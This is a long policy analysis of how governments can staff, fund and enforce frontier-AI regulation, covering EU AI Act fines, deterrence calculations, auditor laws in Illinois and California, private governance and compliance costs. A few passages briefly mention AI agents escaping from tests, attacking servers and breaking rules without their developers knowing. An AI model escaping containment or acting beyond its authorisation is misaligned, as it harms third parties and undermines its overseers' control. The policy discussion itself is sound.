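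The usual maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq applies the same maximum to developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access, and Article 101 of the Act supports this. Lawfare gives a lower maximum for these offences, 1 percent or €7.5 million, which seems to come from a separate rule on AI systems. The difference matters because, under the lower maximum, a developer could withhold information to hide a breach and risk a smaller fine than it would for the breach itself.

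The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules by early December. Its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take time. Duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. The Commission is still willing to fine large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, as etailment reports.

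Data protection shows how slowly a regulator with strong powers can enforce the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. It opened an inquiry into Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States in August 2020 and fined the company €1.2 billion 33 months later, in May 2023. Its draft decision contained no fine, but the board of European data-protection regulators overruled it. In an earlier case against WhatsApp, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, which rose to €225 million after the board intervened.

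These cases show that delay and reluctance can weaken a regulator with ample legal powers. Lawfare argues that the AI Act avoids part of the problem because the Commission fines model developers directly instead of depending on 27 national authorities with uneven resources. That removes the risk of a reluctant lead country, but it also means that no other regulator can step in if the Commission is slow or under political pressure. If a fine took 33 months, a developer that released a major model every six months would release five more before it arrived.

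### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected fine is larger than what it saves by breaking the rule:

$$P \times F > G$$

A fine deters a company only if *P* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *P* is the chance that the regulator catches and fines the company, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million, and skipping a required set of tests would save it €50 million. The maximum fine deters the developer only if *P* is above 50/600, or 8.3 percent.

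The regulator at the start of this section has a 7.2 percent chance (*P*) of fining a company for a breach. The expected fine is €43 million, less than the company gains by breaking the rule. If the regulator hired people who raised its chance of learning about a breach from 40 to 50 percent, *P* would rise to 9 percent and the expected fine to €54 million, enough to make obeying the better choice for the company.

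Raising the maximum fine could achieve the same result. At the Digital Services Act's maximum of 6 percent of turnover, the expected fine would be €86 million even without the new staff. In this simple model, doubling the fine raises the expected fine as much as doubling the chance of being fined.

But better detection has advantages over a higher maximum fine. A higher maximum requires new legislation and helps only if the regulator is willing to impose it. It also can't make up for a very low chance of detection. If *P* were 1 percent, the fine would have to exceed €5 billion, a quarter of the company's turnover. Better detection also lets officials correct a dangerous practice sooner, which a larger fine does not do by itself.

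The threshold of 8.3 percent is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Cost to the company if caught | Gain from the breach | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid at once | €600m | €50m | 8.3% |
| The fine is a quarter of the maximum | €150m | €50m | 33.3% |
| The company saves €50m a year for four years | €600m | €200m | 33.3% |
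| The fine arrives after three years, discounted at 10% a year | €451m | €50m | 11.1% |
| The company also loses €200m in business from customers who no longer trust it | €800m | €50m | 6.3% |
| An order to withdraw the model costs another €400m | €1,000m | €50m | 5.0% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, because the Commission sets fines according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and will rarely impose the maximum. A regulator with an 80 percent chance of success at each of the five steps would complete all five 33 percent of the time, just short of the threshold. Fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter this breach. Deterrence must also come from reputational damage and withdrawal orders, and a withdrawal order can cost a company more than any fine if the model earns a lot in Europe.

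The model also assumes that the company knows it is breaking a rule. Virkkunen's remark suggests that this is often false when an AI agent breaks the rule. A fine can then work only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to watch their agents more closely.

Heavy fines for incidents can also give developers a reason to keep quiet. A developer that discovers and reports its own breach pays €600 million if it receives the maximum fine. If it says nothing, its expected fine is €43 million. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the regulator would have to cut the fine for companies that come forward to less than €43 million, or make silence much riskier. Heavy fines can therefore weaken the step at which this regulator already does worst.

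### Making a decision hold abroad

The most advanced models come mainly from the United States and China, so European decisions have to be effective against foreign companies. Chinese developers were among those that received the August requests, according to the news site Arab48. The EU's leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. A developer with many European customers has a lot to lose by ignoring the Commission, but the risk may be close to zero for one that publishes its model for free download and has no European revenue.

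An order to withdraw a model also applies only in the EU, so the developer could still train the model further or sell it elsewhere. An agent that escaped from a test in California could still attack a server in Paris.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over how far European rules spread by themselves. One side argues that developers can comply cheaply in Europe alone, because they can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for European customers. Privacy law was different, since companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the European version becomes the global one. Both arguments can be right about different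 rules, because a training summary is easy to limit to one market, while a safeguard built into the model is harder to remove for the others.

Foreign governments can also oppose enforcement, and more inspectors or a larger budget would not remove that obstacle. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that the planned proceedings could increase tensions.

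A regulator's estimate of its reach should also include the chance of losing on appeal. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) counted 282 laws and policies on online misinformation in force around the world, and another 34 that governments had repealed or withdrawn or that courts had struck down. These figures don't predict how AI laws will fare, because restrictions on speech face constitutional objections that rules on model testing mostly don't.

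American export controls are a harder test, because the US government claims authority over some goods made in other countries with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces these controls, which cover advanced AI chips. In April 2023 it fined Seagate $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei with hard drives worth about $1.1 billion. The bureau estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A penalty of exactly twice the profit deters a company only if the chance of a penalty is above 50 percent.

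The bureau has strong reach over an exporter like Seagate because the company has offices and assets in the United States. Its reach over a reseller in another country depends on finding out where the goods went, and it has had very few people to do that. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. To illustrate with invented figures, an officer who made three checks a week for 45 weeks a year would take about 15 years to visit 2,000 buyers. Even at three times that pace, it would take about five years. In this case the law already reaches abroad, and staffing is the tighter limit.

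### Powers in twenty jurisdictions

Few governments have even the EU's formal powers. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and in nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the UK. They looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with a way to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. If a full search found no such provision, they recorded that as a finding.

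Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Only 9 of the 144 public bodies in the mapping are dedicated AI regulators, and almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds. The gap between AISI's expertise and its powers is therefore typical of such bodies.

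The prohibitions have a similar weakness. They cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement can begin only after harm occurs. A ban on using AI to make a weapon lets police act against the user, but it gives nobody a reason to test the model before release.

The mapping leaves out defence and national security, where many of the relevant rules are secret, and it counts provisions without measuring how well anyone enforces them. It may also understate some countries' reach. Four in five of the public bodies have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, but those mandates can still be strong. For example, the GDPR, under which Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, doesn't mention general-purpose AI but applies to AI developers that misuse personal data.

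## Adding or borrowing capacity

A government whose regulator lacks people, knowledge or power can build up the regulator, borrow outside experts, or hand part of the work to private bodies and software. Whichever it chooses, it still needs some officials who could do the work themselves, because otherwise nobody in government can tell whether the help is any good.

### Higher pay and faster hiring

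The most direct remedy is to exempt specialist posts from ordinary civil-service rules on pay, selection and nationality. AISI has much of this freedom, but the EU AI Office does not. The head of an office usually can't waive these rules, so the first delay is waiting for a political decision.

A narrow pay exemption costs less than a general pay rise. When the invented regulator raised everyone's pay to attract 20 more people, each recruit added €200,000 a year to its costs. If it could pay the higher rate to the recruits alone, each would add €125,000. But existing staff would earn €25,000 less than new colleagues doing the same work, and if 20 of them left, the regulator would have no more staff than before. A narrow exemption is safer when it covers skills that no existing staff have.

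Slow hiring is cheaper to fix. Cutting recruitment and vetting from nine months to three would raise the first-year work of 20 new officials from five full-time equivalents to 15, and the regulator would pay only salaries it had already budgeted. It would be unwise to rush security vetting for people who will handle unreleased models, so the regulator would do better to save time by running interviews, skills tests and vetting in parallel.

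Raising pay helps less when public bodies compete for the same few specialists, as the AI Office and AISI do, because a raise at one draws staff away from the other.

### Fees on regulated companies

Fees can give a regulator income that doesn't depend on taxpayers. If 15 developers equally split the cost of 120 reviewers at $200,000 each, each developer would pay $1.6 million, or about 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The money could arrive within a budget year, but hiring would take longer, and a pay ceiling could still keep the posts empty.

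The best-known precedent is American drug regulation, where companies have paid user fees since 1992. Von Knebel reports that these fees fund a significant part of the FDA's drug reviews, and that approvals have become faster while more drugs have been withdrawn for safety reasons. This correlation doesn't establish that faster reviews led to more withdrawals. Hurried reviewers may have missed dangers, but withdrawals could also have risen because the agency approved more drugs or monitored them more closely after approval. A fairer test would compare withdrawals per approved drug, for similar drugs, before and after the fees began.

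A regulator's dependence on industry comes as much from how it is paid as from how much it is paid. A regulator that earns a fee for each application has a reason to keep applicants happy, especially if they could apply elsewhere. An annual charge that every developer owes regardless of the regulator's decisions weakens that incentive.

California's AB 1405, one of two laws on AI auditors that the state enacted in September 2026, requires auditors to pay annual registration fees into a state fund. The responsible agency can spend the money only after the Legislature appropriates it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This protects the agency's independence from the auditors, but it also means the state can collect the fees without paying for any staff.

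Fees also work badly when few people pay them. The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and covered the whole cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with a tenth of that if 500 registered. A high flat fee would drive out universities and nonprofits first, although they may depend least on the industry's money.

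### Seconded staff and expert panels

Secondment brings in people from companies or universities for a limited time. Britain and Singapore run such schemes, and Canada aims to place 50 outside leaders in its public service. The specialists can start within months and cost roughly a salary each, but their knowledge leaves with them unless they train permanent staff.

The evidence on divided loyalties is mixed. Von Knebel cites research that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become good at the job. He also cites evidence that commissioners who later join the industry become more supportive of it in their final year in office. Both findings can be true, since officials may build a reputation first and start doing favours only when they are about to leave.

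As a precaution, a regulator can keep departing officials off cases that involve a likely employer. If specialists stay for three years and can't work on those cases in their final year, the regulator loses a third of their time on what may be its most important work. A ban on taking industry jobs afterwards avoids that loss but discourages recruits. A small office may do better to let seconded staff design and run tests while permanent officials decide how to respond to the results.

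Expert panels are quicker and cheaper to set up, but they add little labour. If each of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel worked ten eight-hour days a year (an invented figure), the panel would supply 3.2 full-time equivalents. The panel's power to trigger an evaluation by issuing an alert matters more than the hours its members work.

The choice of members can affect a panel's advice. The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel reports that proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens were removed from the group's guidelines. Even a better-balanced panel's advice can go unread. To guard against this, the AI Office could publish a table of its panel's alerts and explain why it accepted or rejected each one, as two regulators in Peru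 do with the comments they receive.

A regulator can also contract with private evaluators, which lets it pay market rates without changing its own pay scale. But the firms best able to test frontier models are likely to want developers as clients. The regulator can require these firms to disclose any work they do for developers, though if every qualified firm has the same conflict, the regulator still won't have an independent one to hire.

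A permanent institute outside government would be more independent but much slower. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes one with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, or roughly $860,000 per scholar including overheads. It would, for example, study whether developers' safety frameworks change their behaviour and establish shared facts after incidents. It would work without access to models, so it could help officials write rules but could not test the models.

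Wallsten wants an irrevocable endowment because other arrangements have proved fragile. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. The endowment would have to be $300 million at a payout of 4 percent a year. His model is the RAND Corporation. RAND and affiliated researchers took about fifteen years to develop the basic concepts of nuclear strategy, so a regime that has to work by 2028 can't count on a similar institute.

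### Independent auditors in Illinois and California

Auditors can take over much of the checking. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives January 2028 as the start date for the audits. The Paypers gives January 2027, which is when the law takes effect.

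California's AB 1405 instead requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations." Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and the enacted text of SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

| | Illinois | California |
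|---|---|---|
| Audit required | Every year, for large frontier developers | No |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The company that wants the audit |
| Who approves the auditor | The law sets standards for expertise and financial conflicts | The Government Operations Agency registers auditors and designates the expert ones |
| Who sees the findings | The public gets a redacted summary, and state officials get the report | The audited company |
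| When it starts | Audits from January 2028 | Designation criteria due by May 2027, compulsory registration from January 2029 |

EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* describes the Illinois standards for auditors. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes full audit reports going to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, but Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes summarised and redacted ones. Full reports would be far more useful, because developers will probably want to redact the details that officials would need to check an auditor's reasoning.

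California therefore has an auditor credential that nobody needs. Illinois will require audits but, as far as these accounts show, has no comparable state credential, so it could accept auditors that California had designated. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations by mid-November on placing designated auditors inside frontier companies and having them verify developers' safety frameworks. The order also brought forward the opening of the auditor registry to 2027, though the article gives both May and December as the opening month.

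The Illinois penalties may be too low on their own to ensure that developers buy a thorough audit. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, 3,000 hours of auditing would cost $1.2 million, while the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a second. Developers will probably comply anyway, because a missing audit would be embarrassing and the sums are small for them.

Defining what the auditor measures is a harder problem. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some force, because the Illinois audits test compliance with a safety framework that the developer wrote. If the developer commits to "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what that means. A developer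 can also pass the audit while doing very little if its framework requires very little.

Common standards would reduce both problems, but someone has to write them. California's agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the state will borrow the industry's knowledge to decide who may audit the industry. OpenAI supported both California laws, but according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance complained that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this complaint by directing the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and accept audits done for similar requirements.

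### Who audits the auditor

In both Illinois and California, an auditor can work for the company it audits. SB 813 lets designated auditors accept market-rate payment from that company but not payment that depends on the result. This keeps the company from buying a good report outright, but the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. When only a few developers are large enough to need an audit, losing one client could cost the auditor a large share of its income.

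California's agency can investigate registered auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. The public can report misconduct. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but CalMatters' summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board, which may know a lot about auditing but little about AI.

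Designated auditors must send the state an annual report on their methods, funding and governance. The report doesn't have to include their findings, so officials could notice that an auditor used a weak test but would have no routine way to learn that the auditor had missed a dangerous flaw.

Boeing's self-certification, which von Knebel links to the 737 MAX disasters, shows why that matters. An outside auditor is more independent than a manufacturer's own employees, but a regulator that relies on either must be able to repeat part of their work, because otherwise it can check only that the paperwork arrived.

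A regulator needs far fewer staff to repeat a sample of private auditors' reviews than to do every review itself. Suppose private auditors carry out the 60 reviews a year, each taking 3,000 hours, that would otherwise need 120 officials. If the regulator spends 40 hours reading each report and repeats six reviews in full, it needs about 14 full-time equivalents. But those 14 have to be as skilled as the auditors, and they would be spread thinly across ten specialist fields.

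Sampling also catches careless auditors slowly. If an auditor botches four of its 20 reviews each year, a regulator that repeats two at random has a 37 percent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. Over three years the chance rises to 75 percent. A regulator that can't wait that long should start by repeating reviews of the models whose failures would do the most harm.

Accreditation can fail by being too strict as well as too lax. American credit rating agencies lobbied for high barriers to official recognition, and von Knebel links the resulting oligopoly to the 2008 financial crisis. Few people have the expertise to audit AI, so high standards would exclude most applicants at first. Auditors would also recruit from the same pool as the regulator and pay more, so when a law requires audits, they can hire away some of the officials who were supposed to oversee those audits.

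### Private governance

Ball (2025) goes further in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposing that private bodies write the standards too. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members once a year. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over harm other people caused by misusing their models, unless the member had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

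The proposal's main attraction is that the state would need little capacity at the start. The commission would have to judge whether applicants were technically competent, but would not need enough staff to test every model. Private bodies could pay market salaries, specialise in particular kinds of developer and work across state lines. If one body's standards proved slow or useless, developers could switch to another body, whereas a bad government standard may last for years.

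Ball also makes a good case against the main alternative, relying on the courts. Without such a scheme, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI may end up setting the first real safety standards, in whatever order cases arrive. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in American injury litigation reaches the victims. Because developers now update models almost weekly, he would have the private bodies oversee whole companies instead of individual models. In the workload example, one 3,000-hour audit of each of 15 companies would take 30 full-time equivalents, compared with 120 for four such reviews of each company.

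The private bodies might compete for developers by being lenient. Ball proposes to deter this through collective punishment. If the commission found a body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. A careful company would then avoid a lax certifier, because the actions of the certifier's other clients could lead to the company losing its protection.

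The threat works only if a company would stay unprotected for long enough. Suppose protection is worth $400 million a year to a developer, a lenient body saves it $10 million a year, and the lenient body has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its licence. If the developer can join another body within three months, its expected loss is $5 million a year, and the lenient body is still the more profitable choice. If it has to wait two years, the expected loss is $40 million. The break-even wait with these invented figures is six months, so a scheme that lets developers switch freely would need an exception that delays clients of a body that has lost its licence.

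The threat of revocation also weakens as more developers join the same certifier. If most developers had chosen one lenient certifier, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and a commission might look for reasons not to do it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct, which leaves ordinary leniency largely unpunished. A commission that could also impose intermediate penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients, would be able to threaten certifiers more credibly.

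The scheme also does not avoid the shortage of specialists. The private bodies would probably have to hire from the frontier companies, and some of the people they hired would still own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, or capping the proportion of staff who recently worked in the industry. Stricter limits would make the bodies more independent but leave them with fewer people who understand the models.

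The protection also would not have covered incidents like those of summer 2026, because Ball keeps developers liable when a model they are using internally escapes and harms someone. That is sensible, but it means the scheme's main reward is unrelated to containment. A private body could still make secure testing a condition of membership.

California's experience suggests that the reward for volunteering is politically the hardest part of such a scheme to keep. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, was the source of SB 813, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify developers. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according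 to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. With so little to gain in court, developers may see no reason to volunteer, and California could end up with well-qualified auditors with few frontier clients.

### AI tools for supervision and compliance

AI could also reduce the work oversight requires. Ball expects advanced AI to let small teams automate test creation and use AI agents to monitor developers. This is a prediction, so a regulator shouldn't plan to hire fewer people because of it.

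The likely saving depends on how much of a review the tools can do. Suppose officials spend half of an 800-hour review writing routine tests, running them and reading the logs, and software lets them finish that half in a fifth of the time. The review then takes 480 hours, and the regulator with 60 reviews a year needs 19 full-time equivalents instead of 32. If officials also spend 100 hours per review checking the software's work, it needs 23. Even with perfect, instant software it would need 16, because people would still have to do the other half of each review.

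That other half includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, whether a developer's explanation is believable and which harms deserve a test. An official also has to defend an order in court, which is difficult if the reasons came from a system whose judgement nobody can explain. A regulator could measure what the tools add by giving two teams the same model with planted flaws and letting only one team use the software. The comparison should count the flaws each team missed as well as the hours it spent.

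The strongest tools for checking AI models may come from the companies being regulated. A regulator that used an OpenAI system to check OpenAI's models would depend on the company to assess the evidence as well as supply it. Using a competitor's system would avoid this dependence but might expose OpenAI's secrets to the competitor, unless the regulator ran the system on its own computers.

Developers will use AI for compliance too, which should make the paperwork cheaper but can also make it longer. If a company can produce a 300-page risk assessment in an afternoon, the document's length is no longer evidence that anyone thought about the risks. Officials would need their own software to keep up with the reading, and each side would spend part of the time it saved handling text the other side's AI had generated.

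### Which part of capacity each option relieves

The ratings below are rough judgements. Enforcement reach gains least, because most of the options supply people or knowledge rather than legal powers.

| Option | Staffing | Technical expertise | Enforcement reach | Time to effect | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and hiring exemptions | Strong | Strong | None | Months, once approved | Public bodies outbid one another |
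| Fees on companies | Strong if posts can be filled | Indirect | None | A budget year, then hiring time | Vacancies, or dependence on those who pay |
| Secondments | Small | Strong but temporary | None | Months | Favours to a future employer |
| Expert panel | Very small | Moderate | Some, if its alerts have legal force | Months | Unbalanced membership or ignored advice |
| Independent auditors | Strong | Moderate | Some, if officials receive full reports | One to two years | Auditors protect their contracts |
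| Private governance | Strong | Moderate | Only over developers that join | Several years | Competition on leniency |
| AI tools | Moderate | Small | Small | Unknown until tested | Errors that nobody checks |

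## Estimating the costs

Public cost is the easiest of the three to estimate, because legislatures usually ask for a figure before they vote. Developers publish very little about their compliance costs, and estimating the cost of delay requires estimating sales that never happened.

### What each regime would cost a government

California provides the best evidence on the cost of disclosure rules. In August 2025, the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to a California Legislature fiscal analysis. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and secretaries. At $2 million a year, that is about $250,000 per position. The department said it could not do the work without new funding.

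These figures are for a draft that sent the incident reports to the Attorney General. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, but the California Legislature's last analysis repeated the old figures and added nothing for that office. The true cost could therefore be somewhat higher. New York's $10.4 million is larger, but part of it pays for computer systems.

Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that a single successful penalty case would more than recover the state's costs. That was plausible under the draft's penalties, but the final version caps penalties at $1 million, so the state would need two maximum penalties a year to cover the department's annual cost of $2 million. Court time adds little to the total. A courtroom costs California about $1,000 an hour, so a 20-day trial at six hours a day would cost $120,000, less than one lawyer's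 annual cost.

Stricter regimes cost more to run. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative for a state commission that would certify frontier companies every year, investigate them and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their systems' capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost "tens of millions of dollars annually", mostly paid by the companies, but did not break the figure down.

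A rough calculation for government evaluation gives a similar result. The regulator in the workload example needed 32 reviewers for brief reviews or 120 for thorough ones. At $250,000 per reviewer, that is $8 million or $30 million a year. Suppose computing adds $50,000 to each of the 60 reviews if they are brief, or $250,000 if they are thorough, and the regulator also employs ten lawyers and rule-writers at $250,000 each. The total is then $13.5 million to $47.5 million a year. If the reviewers cost $500,000 each, because AI specialists are paid more, the range rises to $21.5 million to $77.5 million.

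| Scenario | Public cost a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | About $2m | California's estimate for a draft of SB 53 |
| 2. Government evaluation | $14m to $78m | The calculation above |
| 3. Independent audit | $3.5m to $10m | Fourteen officials who recheck audits, or California's estimate for registering auditors |
| 4. Approval before release | Tens of millions | The proposed California commission, which has weaker powers |
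| 5. Limit on training | At least $16m | The 64 site inspectors in the earlier example, without analysts or equipment |

The last row is a lower bound. Monitoring devices for millions of chips could cost far more than the inspectors, but many of these devices do not exist yet and so have no price.

Regulation can also cost a government tax revenue if companies leave. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) made this argument against SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It estimated that one "AI-related industry" paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. This figure overstates what was at stake, because the industry code CalChamber used covers most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. Still, losing 1 percent of that revenue would cost the state $18.6 million a year, as much as some of the regulators in the table cost.

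How likely companies are to leave California depends on which companies the law covers. Moving to Texas would not exempt a developer from a law that covers everyone who sells in California. But the proposed commission would regulate only companies that do substantial AI research in the state, which would give them a reason to do that research elsewhere. The Legislative Analyst's Office considered the effect on tax revenue uncertain.

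### Compliance with the EU's rules

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank wanted stricter rules and used its results to argue for them. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation, and tried to count only work that developers would not have done anyway.

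The estimate assumes that internal evaluation requires five extra people for three months, paid at San Francisco rates, and that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training computation. It bases the price of external evaluation on interviews and on similar checks in other industries. It adds a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

| Training computation | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment |
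|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61m | €0.8m | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234m | €1.0m | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457m | €1.0m | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993m | €1.4m | 0.07% |

Investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the cost of compliance less than doubles, because most of the work is the same whatever the model's size.

The percentages are probably too low, because the investment figures include the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. Counting only a quarter of the hardware cost toward GPT-4 would raise compliance from 0.22 percent to about 0.7 percent of the investment. Five extra evaluators may also be too few, but with fifty, the compliance cost for the largest model would rise to about €7 million, still under 0.4 percent of the investment. Compliance is therefore cheap compared with training even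 if the inputs contain large errors.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate is for a draft that never became law. It leaves out the cost of cybersecurity, which the draft also required, and the final rules have a separate chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the final Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act.

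Some evidence suggests that the Code adds little to what leading companies already do. Tech Policy Press' *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready* points out that many of them had already published safety frameworks under an international agreement made in Seoul. It adds that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledged that the Code largely matches best practice. The Forum's acknowledgment is better evidence than a supporter's assurance because the industry had no obvious reason to understate its burden.

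However, a legal duty burdens a company even if it already does the required work. A company can drop a voluntary test that turns out to be useless, or skip one when a rival is about to release a model. Once the test is compulsory, the company loses that option and has to keep records that would satisfy a court. Removing some of that flexibility is the purpose of the law, since a regulator wants the test to happen even when the company is most tempted to skip it.

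### Why the 2021 figures do not fit

Much higher figures for the AI Act still circulate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, when the Commission was preparing its proposal and general-purpose models were not yet the focus of the debate.

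Figures like these describe high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems can be small, so modest paperwork makes up a large share of their cost. A percentage from a small system can't be used to estimate compliance costs for a large model. Applying 17 percent to GPT-4 would give a compliance bill of €78 million, about 75 times The Future Society's estimate. High-risk systems also have different legal duties from general-purpose models.

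The absolute figures from that period are more useful. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for a high-risk system, a quality management system would cost roughly €330,000 and technical documentation €20,000 to €30,000. The Future Society reused these amounts for general-purpose models, reasoning that these models are more complex but face less strict duties. A quarter to nearly half of its estimate therefore depends on an analogy with much smaller products.

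### Compliance with state laws

There seems to be no public estimate of what any state's frontier law costs a developer. The sponsors of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. If a large developer needed five extra staff at $300,000 each to prepare its framework, model reports and quarterly summaries, the work would cost $1.5 million a year.

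The Illinois law will probably be more expensive. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) counts the safety framework and the annual audit among the law's most burdensome duties, and suggests that developers consider a trial audit beforehand. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that large developers must also pay assessments towards the cost of running the regime, as in New York.

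*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives prices for audits at four levels of assurance, though its authors describe them as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Gathers direct evidence for months and checks that the tested model is the one in use | $1m or more | A near-term goal |
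| 3. High | Has continuous access to all of the company's activities | Several million a year | Very difficult |
| 4. Very high | Can detect even small hidden training runs | Several million a year | Not feasible yet |

The third level costs a few million dollars more than the second, which a leading developer could easily pay. It can't buy the third level today because the methods and the auditors are not ready. The estimates leave out the cost of the time that the developer's own engineers spend answering questions, which could exceed the auditor's fee if the audit is thorough.

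OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement suggests that the company expects to be able to afford compliance. It could also mean that OpenAI expects compliance to be harder for its smaller rivals, since a large company can gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs by the same amount.

### Against revenue and capital spending

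The leading developers' revenue is so large that they would not notice any of these costs. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in late September 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which relies on unnamed sources. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a whole year, so they could overstate what the companies will earn.

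Compliance spending of $50 million a year, several times more than any of the estimates above, would be 0.07 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue, or about six hours of sales. If true revenue were half the reported figure, it would be about twelve hours.

Compliance costs also look small next to capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This figure is planned rather than audited spending, and much of it pays for computers that the companies rent to others. If each company spent $50 million on compliance, the total would be about 0.03 percent of the planned investment.

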